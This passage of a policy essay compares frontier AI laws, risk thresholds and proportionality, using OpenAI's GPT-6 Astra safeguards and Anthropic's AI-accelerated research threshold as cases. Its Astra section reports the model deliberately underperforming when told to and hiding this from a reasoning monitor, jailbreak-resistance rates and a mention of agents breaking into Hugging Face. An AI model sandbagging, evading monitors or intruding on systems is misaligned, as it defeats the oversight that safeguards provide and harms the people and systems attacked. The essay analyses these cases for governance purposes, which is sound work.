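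The EU's rule therefore does better than California's at excluding some choices, though much depends on how boldly the Commission interprets "appropriate". The comparison is more mixed for detection, because the Commission sees more than California's officials do, but the Californian public gets the text of the framework and the reasons for changing it, so it can compare versions.

The laws differ most in their penalties. If the developer broke its framework rather than revising it, and released the model a month early without the filters, it might gain $200 million, the invented figure used earlier. In California, the maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million, which would not deter the developer even if it was certain to be caught. The Attorney General would have to prove more than 200 violations for the fines to exceed the gain. In the EU, the fine could reach 3% of the developer's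 $50 billion annual revenue, or $1.5 billion. The $200 million gain is about 13% of that, so the maximum fine would deter the developer if its chance of being caught and fined was above about 13%.

This calculation leaves out lawsuits by victims and damage to the company's reputation, which could easily cost it more than a Californian fine. It also assumes the Commission would impose the maximum, which regulators seldom do. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years.

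### Federal law and Amodei's proposals

In the United States, federal law could still displace, or pre-empt, the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for a federal framework to replace many of them. However, an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. At the end of November 2026, the main federal rules under discussion for frontier models were still proposals.

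The most detailed proposal came from Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), who set out principles for a law on frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and that regulators could block a training run, internal use or a release if the risk was unacceptable. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with access similar to that of employees.

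Amodei would also slow down recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build more capable successors. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Anthropic itself is trying a wait of only 14 days. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* attributed the difference to the pressure to keep up with rivals. A company might want a law that binds everyone because it would lose ground if it waited 90 days alone.

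The last principle matters most for capability thresholds. Amodei prefers these thresholds to caps on computing power. He would ban training or deploying models that cross them without corresponding improvements in safety. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a qualified agency would set the thresholds, and the essay doesn't propose values for them. The proposal would therefore take both the choice of thresholds and the final determination away from the developer, which neither the EU's Code nor the state laws do.

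Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposes broad pre-emption. If Congress took this approach, California could keep its publication requirements while a federal agency set the thresholds.

Some critics think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A ban would remove the choice of safeguards, but someone would still have to decide which models were too powerful to control and on what evidence.

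### Who constrains the regulator

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, that Anthropic's Dario Amodei offered a lot on aligning AI but nothing on aligning the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also feared that incumbents would write the rules and keep others out. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, makes a related complaint that the outside evaluators would come from organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

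Le Pogam's objection is partly right. An agency that sets a threshold, decides whether a model has reached it and can extend a waiting period would have much of the discretion that people worry about companies having. Its officials wouldn't profit from an early release, but they might give in to political pressure, protect established companies, or delay every release because nobody would blame them for the lost benefits.

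The power to extend the wait would be especially large. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American developers are often only a few months apart. If an agency extended a 90-day wait by another 90 days, a company could lose its whole lead. No published account of the proposal gives a maximum length or the grounds for an extension.

The agency would still face constraints. According to Hot Air's own summary, any power to block a model would follow a defined administrative process. Courts would also ordinarily review an American agency's decisions, as they did in *State Farm* and *MetLife*. In Europe, the Commission has consulted on rules for its own evaluations and enforcement proceedings. The draft covers how the Commission may obtain access to a model, its source code and its weights, and sets criteria for the appointment and independence of outside experts, according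 to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*. Such independence criteria would address part of Hot Air's complaint.

As in the MetLife case, these constraints mostly protect companies from an agency that is too strict. Amodei's plan could also guard against an agency that is too lenient by requiring it to publish its reasons whether it clears or blocks a model, and by letting independent scientists challenge either decision.

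## Proportionality to a chosen level of protection

Scientists who wanted to challenge an agency's decision on a model would need a standard to judge it by. Proportionality is an obvious candidate, because it asks whether a safeguard is too much or too little for the risk. EU courts test a measure in three steps:

- Suitability: the measure must help to achieve a legitimate aim.
- Necessity: no less burdensome measure would achieve the aim equally well.
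- Balance: the burden must not be excessive compared with the aim.

The European Commission's 2000 guidelines use "proportionality" more narrowly. Under them, a measure is proportionate if it fits the chosen level of protection, and comparing benefits and costs is a separate criterion.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model would cause 40 expected deaths a year without safeguards, and that its developer has decided to accept at most 10. It has three options:

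| Measure | Yearly cost | Expected deaths left | Net benefit at $10 million per death avoided | Net benefit at $30 million per death avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse filters | $50 million | 15 | $200 million | $700 million |
| Filters and identity checks | $200 million | 8 | $120 million | $760 million |
| Withholding the model | $2 billion | 0 | −$1.6 billion | −$800 million |

All three measures are suitable in the loose sense that they reduce the risk, but filters alone don't reduce it to 10 deaths. The necessity step favours filters with identity checks, the cheapest way to get deaths below 10. At the balance step, a judge could still find $200 million a year excessive. Under the Commission's narrower test, a measure only has to fit the chosen level of protection. Filters alone fall short of that level, and withholding the model goes well beyond it.

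Cost-benefit analysis doesn't need the limit of 10 deaths. It places a dollar value on each death avoided, subtracts each option's cost from the total, and selects the option with the largest net benefit. At $10 million per death, that option is filters alone, even though they leave more deaths than the developer said it would accept. At $30 million, it is filters plus identity checks. Cost-benefit analysis can therefore help someone choose a level of protection, whereas proportionality takes that level as given.

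### Why an unstated level is a problem

Filters would be enough if the developer in this example accepted 20 deaths, but it would have to withhold the model if it accepted only 5. If it stated no level, it could defend any of the three measures as proportionate. The necessity step would still rule out a measure that cost more than the identity checks and saved fewer people, but few developers would propose such a measure.

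Most safety frameworks specify which abilities call for stronger safeguards, but not how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung observed that many companies seemed to consider harms and benefits to society but had no clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that developers still mostly used capability thresholds to decide which risks were acceptable.

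OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. "Sufficiently" suggests that the risk doesn't have to be as low as possible, but the framework doesn't state how low it must be, so the level of protection is undefined. The framework defines how bad a harm must be to count as severe but gives no acceptable probability for it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored OpenAI 10% on a criterion for expressing risk tolerance as scenarios with probabilities.

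A developer might reply that a level of protection can be expressed in words. The EU treaty requires only a "high" level, and the court in *Pfizer* upheld the antibiotics ban without asking for a number. Numbers can also give a false impression of precision when nobody knows how often terrorists will attempt an attack.

A level of protection expressed in words can work if it gives people something to compare an AI model with. When American regulators set safety goals for nuclear power, they compared it with coal. An AI developer could similarly promise that its model would add no more risk of a biological attack than a good university library. People would disagree about borderline cases, but a model that guided novices through the laboratory work would clearly break the promise. It is much harder to say what would break a promise to minimize risk "sufficiently". *Pfizer* is also a poor guide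 for AI companies, which lack the political responsibility of the EU institutions.

Regulators can also combine numerical limits with a verbal standard. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, an operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Koessler and colleagues report complaints that this standard is vague and discourages innovation. But the upper limit reduces the harm the vagueness can do, because an operator can't use the cost of safety to justify a risk above it.

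### Setting the risk threshold first

Koessler and colleagues propose that developers use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds. A developer would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then build a risk model that traces how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm. It would use the risk model to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the acceptable limit, and set the capability threshold there. The risk model would also help identify safeguards that bring the risk back down.

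A threshold expressed as a limit on expected deaths would let a developer compare different dangers in the same units. If its cyber threshold allowed ten times as many expected deaths as its biological one, it could move money and staff to reducing cyber risk. Choosing the limit in advance would also make it harder for the developer to accept whatever level of risk it estimates for a finished model.

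The main objection is that risk estimates for AI are unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weak points in society. A company could also exploit the uncertainty to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that separate assessors each estimate one stage of an attack, which would make it harder for any one of them to manipulate the overall estimate.

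For these reasons, they recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. A company could find that one of its capability thresholds allowed too much risk and still keep that threshold, because the model had large benefits or because the company distrusted the estimate. This is a sensible response to bad data, but it gives the company back much of the discretion that the risk threshold was supposed to remove.

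Someone also has to choose the acceptable level of risk. Regulators have mostly copied the limits used in other industries, and a few have looked at the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving. Shipping regulators used a form of cost-benefit analysis based on the ratio of benefits to deaths in aviation, with benefits measured by company revenue. That method would suit AI badly, because revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery. Copying other industries wouldn't settle the level either, because accepted limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in a hundred billion a year, according to a survey Koessler and colleagues cite. They conclude that regulators have the most legitimacy to make the choice, though companies should start experimenting now.

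### From a yearly limit to a capability threshold

The following calculation uses invented numbers throughout. Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack. Let *L* be this limit, *n* the number of attempts per year, and *r* the amount by which the model raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. When these chances are small, the added yearly risk is about *n* × *r*, so the model stays within the limit if

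r ≤ L / n.

With 20 attempts a year, *r* can be at most 5 in a million. A safeguard relaxes this limit. If it blocks a share *b* of the ability the model would add, only 1 − *b* gets through, and the condition becomes

r ≤ L / (n × (1 − b)),

where *r* is now the rise the model would cause without the safeguard. A safeguard that blocks 90% lets the model be ten times more helpful to attackers before it exceeds the same limit.

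| Attempts a year | Permitted rise per attempt, no safeguard | Permitted rise per attempt before a safeguard that blocks 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 in a million | 500 in a million |
| 20 | 5 in a million | 50 in a million |
| 200 | 0.5 in a million | 5 in a million |

A developer still has to convert this rise into an ability it can test. Suppose a novice without the model has a 2% chance of completing the laboratory work and a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting through all the other stages. The overall chance of success is then 10 in a million per attempt. With 20 attempts a year, the model is allowed to raise this to 15 in a million. If it helps only with the laboratory work, it can raise success there from 2% to 3%, so the capability threshold for a model without safeguards is 3%. With a safeguard that blocks 90% of the model's help, the threshold is 12%, measured without the safeguard. Above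 12%, the developer would need a stronger safeguard.

Such small differences are hard to detect. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), a trial would need about 3,800 novices with the model and as many without it to distinguish 2% from 3%, but only about 100 in each group to distinguish 2% from 12%. A developer could run the smaller trial but hardly the larger one, so it would have to rely on cheaper tests to decide whether a model needed any safeguards.

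The number of attempts matters even more. If it is known only to be between 2 and 200, the permitted rise could be anything from 50 to 0.5 in a million. Under the same limit, a developer in a hurry could argue for 2 attempts and a cautious one for 200. The model might also increase the number of attempts. If it led ten more people to try, each with an unchanged 10-in-a-million chance of success, the added risk would be 100 in a million, or 1 in 10,000, which is the whole limit.

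The calculation therefore narrows the disagreement, although some discretion remains. If two people disagree about the number of attempts, they can ask an intelligence agency, but they may never discover why they disagree about what counts as "meaningful" assistance. A regulator could also require developers to use the upper end of the range as a safety margin.

It also matters whether the limit applies to each developer or to all of them together, and over what period. If ten developers may each add a risk of 1 in 10,000, together they may add 1 in 1,000. American regulators faced a similar problem with rocket launches. They once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A yearly limit might miss a weapon that takes several years to build.

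### Work since 2024

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) builds on the proposal by Koessler and colleagues and suggests using Bayesian networks to make such estimates more reliable. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked events in which the probability of each event depends on the ones leading to it. Analysts can update the network as evidence comes in. Cyberattacks are a sensible place to start because they are far more common than biological attacks and leave more data.

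The same work overstates California's SB 53 by describing it as requiring measurable thresholds that automatically trigger safeguards. The law leaves it to companies to set the thresholds.

*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on who chooses the threshold. It calls for governments, academics and civil society to help set thresholds, with safety margins for uncertainty. An independent body would have less reason than a developer to assume only two attempts a year.

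The choice of baseline can also make a strict limit ineffective, and developers still use different baselines, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. If a developer's baseline includes the models it expects rivals to release, its own model may seem to add almost no risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that every company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

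### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra is a useful test of proportionality because OpenAI described both the danger and the safeguards in detail. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

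When OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out this level for Astra, it paused internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring Astra wherever the model could use tools. It designated Astra Critical on 1 September.

The main evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's security experts supervised Astra but gave it no technical advice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model took 29 hours to break out of the protections of a browser version that lacked some security features, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A developer that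 wanted to avoid the designation could have emphasized that last result, so OpenAI's conclusion was fairly cautious.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with several layers of safeguards. It had trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests, and separate classifiers check conversations for misuse. Accounts that seem risky get a stricter version of the rules. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber abilities, and vetted defenders were to get access later. Another system monitors the model's reasoning and actions and can stop work that looks unauthorised. OpenAI also encrypted saved copies of the model and isolated its training more strictly.

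Monitoring uses a lot of computation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the monitored inference compute, meaning the computation used to run the models, and says it varies a lot between tasks. This would amount to what Constantin called "a fifth of the machine" only if OpenAI monitored everything. If the monitored work made up 30% of a company's computation, the monitoring would add 6% to the total. The 20% figure comes from internal training and testing. For outside customers' use, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions only a "significant compute cost".

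Not all of this burden comes from the Critical designation either. OpenAI requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which had only reached High. Because Astra might be Critical, OpenAI extended the requirement to every other internal use of Astra with tools. Likewise, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks mainly because its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, an incident that didn't involve Astra.

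### Would more or less have been proportionate?

Astra's safeguards pass the suitability step in its loose sense. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests with prompts designed to get around its training, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. But a refusal rate doesn't measure the share of harm a safeguard prevents, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. The other layers of safeguards exist partly to catch people who keep trying. Four outside firms looked for a way around the safeguards that would leave Astra's cyber skills intact, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria.

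The monitoring has known weaknesses. Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide this, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But a monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught every attack in a different test, where the model tried to break into a decoy system. OpenAI also reports in the system card that it can't automatically pause some API requests.

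Necessity is harder to judge because it requires knowing what a less burdensome safeguard could achieve. OpenAI already saves some computation by running simple detectors on everything and more computationally intensive ones only on suspicious cases. Nobody outside the company can tell whether monitoring with a 5% overhead would have caught almost as much.

The restrictions also burden users. Defenders use proof-of-concept exploits to check whether a flaw is dangerous. On test tasks that required one, Astra completed only 2.4% with its standard safeguards, compared with 92% with the settings for vetted defenders. Verifying users' identities is therefore much less burdensome than blocking everyone, and OpenAI adopted this approach, though at first only for a few users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also stop work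 unrelated to cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, customers would not pay directly for the monitoring. Delays and wrongly blocked work still burden them, however.

At the balance step, these burdens look modest next to the severe harm that OpenAI wants to prevent, but so would those of almost any safeguard if nobody says how likely the harm is. The severity isn't entirely clear either. One scenario OpenAI used to design the safeguards was an intrusion into the financial system with "multibillion-dollar consequences", which could fall far short of the hundreds of billions of dollars in its definition of severe harm.

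OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient, and its framework gives little basis for disputing that. Releasing Astra with no safeguards would certainly have been insufficient. A way around the safeguards that preserved most of the model's cyber skills might also have counted as a failure, though OpenAI didn't say that such a method would have stopped the release. Under the framework, no safeguards would have counted as excessive. OpenAI did expect them to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend", so it seems to have some idea of what would be excessive, but it hasn't said what that is. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI still asks whether its protections are "sufficient" for a model's capabilities and access.

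A stated level of protection would have made the question answerable. Suppose, again with invented figures, that OpenAI had promised Astra would add no more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a cyberattack causing over $10 billion in damage, and that it estimated 20 in 1,000 without safeguards. The safeguards would then have to prevent 95% of the added risk. If monitoring with 5% overhead prevented 90% and monitoring with 20% overhead prevented 96%, the first would be inadequate and the second would be justified. If the version with 5% overhead already prevented 96%, a 20% overhead would be excessive. An outsider would need OpenAI's estimate of the risk without safeguards and the results for both versions to check this.

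## Transparency about thresholds, evidence and determinations

An outsider can check a safeguard against a level of protection only if the developer discloses enough to make the comparison. Four kinds of disclosure matter for capability thresholds:

- Threshold: the wording of the level and the safeguards it calls for.
- Evidence: test results, surveys, forecasts and anything else that bears on whether a model has reached the level.
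- Reasoning: how the developer got from the evidence to its determination, and what it made of results that pointed the other way.
- Changes: what the developer altered in any of these, when and why.

Someone who sees only the threshold can judge whether it is clear and how strict it looks, but not whether a model has reached it. If they also see the evidence, they can apply the threshold themselves and may disagree with the developer. If they see the developer's reasoning too, they can find the step where they disagree. A record of changes lets them see whether the developer reworded a threshold just before a model would have reached it.

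METR's review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows why both the evidence and the reasoning are useful to reviewers. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", a mistake that nobody could have found without the survey results. METR also criticised the argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, a gap that a careful reader could have noticed without seeing any data.

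Changes are the easiest of the four to disclose because they rarely contain anything useful to an attacker or a rival. Anthropic keeps a dated public log of changes to its safety goals. The entry for 10 July 2026 covers the rule for updating the constitution, a document about how its Claude models should behave. Anthropic had planned to update the public text within 90 days of an internal change, and now plans for the public text to match the latest version it has used in training. The entry gives both rules, so readers can judge whether the new one is looser.

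### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

In late 2026, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research became the best-documented case of a close determination. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or if automation helps to double the pace of AI progress.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains how the policy measures a doubling. Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. It can "observe or expect" a doubling, so it doesn't have to wait until one has happened to count it.

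The policy distinguishes a doubling in the pace of progress from a doubling in researchers' productivity. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the training run, and the experiment may fail. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

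Outsiders run into the same difficulty when they work from published figures. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, but they can see what he assumed. Even if his estimate is right, it covers only productivity. Anthropic hadn't published enough for him to estimate the pace of progress in the same way.

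Anthropic's August risk report covered models up to 15 July. In the public version, the company put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

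METR read the private version and calculated that one of its leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. At that rate, Anthropic would make 23.6 months of ordinary progress in a year, just short of a doubling. The description "less than a factor of 2" was true, but it would also have been true of an acceleration of 1.1, which is far below the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

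METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't. Anthropic's determination was therefore defensible, but the public version of its report gave readers little idea how close the decision had been.

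### A determination in a share prospectus

Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and disclosed more about the threshold in its prospectus. Zinner compared three versions of the prospectus with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's newest released model.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred |
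| 2 November | First amendment | It had failed to identify one in time in the past, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | It did not consider that this model had met the threshold, but was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, judging by its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible because Anthropic may count a doubling that it expects, so the company can reach the threshold before any of its models does. But the duty to commission an outside review depends partly on Anthropic having found that a model is over this threshold. If only the company is over it, it isn't clear that the duty applies.

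The second amendment also dropped a sentence stating that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors could see the change by comparing the two amendments, but someone who followed only the safety policy could easily have missed it.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, which is probably one reason this one was so candid. A company may lose some credibility over a vague statement in a risk report, whereas investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. But securities law is meant to protect investors, and a company that isn't selling securities to the public doesn't need to write a prospectus.

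A good reason to let Anthropic decide based on expectations is that benchmark scores rise only after the research behind them, so a company that waits for a clear trend will act late. METR published its review of the July models 113 days after the date the review covered. At twice the normal pace, Anthropic would have made more than seven months of ordinary progress in that time.

But expectations are harder to check than results. According to Zinner, the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR saw forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted them from METR's public report. Outsiders would have had more reason to object if Anthropic had used secret forecasts to declare that it was still far from the threshold. Declaring that it had reached the threshold was more cautious, though news of faster research may also have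 appealed to investors.

Under its policy, Anthropic plans to respond by recording critical AI development activity and using AI to look for threats from staff and models. It also plans ambitious security research and regular tests of its models' alignment. On 10 November, the company was still "evaluating the implications" of its determination and promised further reports.

### Comparing an estimate of 1.9 with a threshold of 2

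On the same day as its review, METR published a separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main estimate that scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

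Whether this estimate reaches a threshold of 2 depends on the standard of proof:

| Rule for the determination | Figure to compare with 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the threshold as reached only if the evidence establishes it | 1.5, the lower bound | Not reached |
| Go by the best estimate | 1.9, the central estimate | Not reached |
| Treat the threshold as reached unless the evidence rules it out | 2.8, the upper bound | Reached |

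The phrase "observe or expect" doesn't make clear which rule applies. If we treat the interval loosely as a range of belief centred on 1.9, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. That is too high to ignore if the threshold is meant as an early warning. OpenAI applied something like the third rule to Astra in August, when it could not rule out the Critical level.

The interval also understates the true uncertainty. Brinsa reports that it covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

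METR also measured something slightly different from what the policy defines. Benchmarks mostly contain well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, while Anthropic's threshold concerns AI progress in general. METR's baseline was Anthropic's earlier average rate, but the policy also requires a comparison with the company's fastest sustained progress without significant help from AI. If the years before late 2025 were unusually slow, METR's figure would overstate the acceleration.

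The cause of the speed-up matters too. METR estimated that AI caused roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026. If the old rate is 1 and the current rate is 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI, the rate would have been 1.18, so AI has made progress about 1.6 times as fast (1.9 / 1.18).

On a strict reading of the policy, the threshold is met only if Anthropic's current rate is double what it would have been without AI. If AI's share of the increase stayed at 80%, the current rate would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one. But the policy also states that automation need only plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, which suggests that twice the old rate is enough. Careful readers could therefore set the cut-off at either 2 or about 2.7 times the old rate, and both figures fall within METR's interval.

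The public evidence also gave a lower estimate than the private evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that the estimate was about 1.7 in the system card for an earlier Haiku model and that adding Anthropic's newer internal models raised it to about 1.9. Three of these models had finished training between July and October. Someone who looked only at released models could still argue that there had been a single jump with no lasting acceleration.

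Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, read the policy and the assessment and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. This doesn't necessarily conflict with her colleagues' view of the July models, because the assessment covered three more months of progress.

### What Anthropic withheld

METR spent 11 weeks on its assessment. Anthropic gave it scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computation, staff surveys, internal documents and about 15 interviews with key employees. Anthropic refused a small number of requests for information it considered too sensitive. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and got no access to them.

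METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models and METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic also redacted most of the reasoning behind the estimate that AI caused 80% of the speed-up.

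In its assessment, METR quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended them in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also promised a report in the following weeks with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stood in relation to its policy.

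METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR warned that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". These disclosures at least let readers give less weight to claims when the evidence for them is missing.

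Readers must take more on trust when a report lacks this kind of disclosure. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, praised Anthropic for voluntarily revealing alarming facts in August, but only on the assumption that it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". The contents page of Anthropic's February report lists one appendix only as redacted. That entry reveals almost nothing about the appendix, but an outside reviewer or regulator can see from it what to ask for.

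METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports since a pilot in October 2025, which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published with reviews by METR and by Anthropic's own staff. METR (2025) received both the redacted and unredacted drafts for the pilot. The terms in 2026 varied:

| Review in 2026 | What METR saw | How it dealt with withheld material |
|---|---|---|
| March, sabotage risk | The unredacted report and other materials | METR summarised the redactions in the public version |
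| May, automated research | The report and some non-public materials | METR did not judge whether it was appropriate to leave out non-public evidence |
| October, misalignment | The internal report only | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing |
| November, automated research | The private report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so |

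The March terms come from METR (2026). The treatment of omissions in May comes from METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the October terms and report making only minor changes after Anthropic's comments. They expected future reviews to have different terms.

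Anthropic had the most formal control in October, when it could have blocked publication entirely. But it redacted far more in November, probably because METR had seen far more that was worth hiding. Evaluators with better access can reach better-informed conclusions, but they may be able to publish a smaller share of the evidence. The October veto was still a bad term, since a company that can suppress an entire review can ensure the public reads only favourable ones.

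Other companies have set similar conditions. *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, by backlist, describes a study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could approve what non-public evidence METR shared.

### When secrecy is justified

Publishing some evidence about dangerous abilities could itself cause harm. If a test showed that a model could solve one difficult step in growing a pathogen, publishing the prompts and answers could help someone make a weapon. The developer could instead publish the type of test, the score and the cut-off. Outsiders could not check individual answers, but they could still see whether the score had crossed the cut-off.

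Anthropic's argument about racing is also reasonable for some of what it withheld. A rival that learned how Anthropic had made its training more efficient could copy the method and release a dangerous model sooner. But Anthropic would also want to hide such a method for commercial reasons, and McCandlish gave both reasons. An outsider who sees only a redaction can't tell which one was decisive.

Secrecy about how close a model is to a threshold is much harder to justify. A rival can't train a better model by learning that Anthropic's research has accelerated by a factor of 1.97. Anthropic had redaction rights over METR's review, yet that figure is now public. It may have become less sensitive between August and November, but its release still suggests that the public report could have been more precise without much harm.

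Developers publish news of their rapid progress even though it may make rivals hurry, with or without technical details. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes an index that Anthropic created to track the automation of its research. Anthropic suggested that other developers publish comparable measurements. Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its models in pretraining has improved over time and asked others to do the same. A company that publishes such general measures has a weak case for hiding, on those grounds, how its progress compares with its own threshold.

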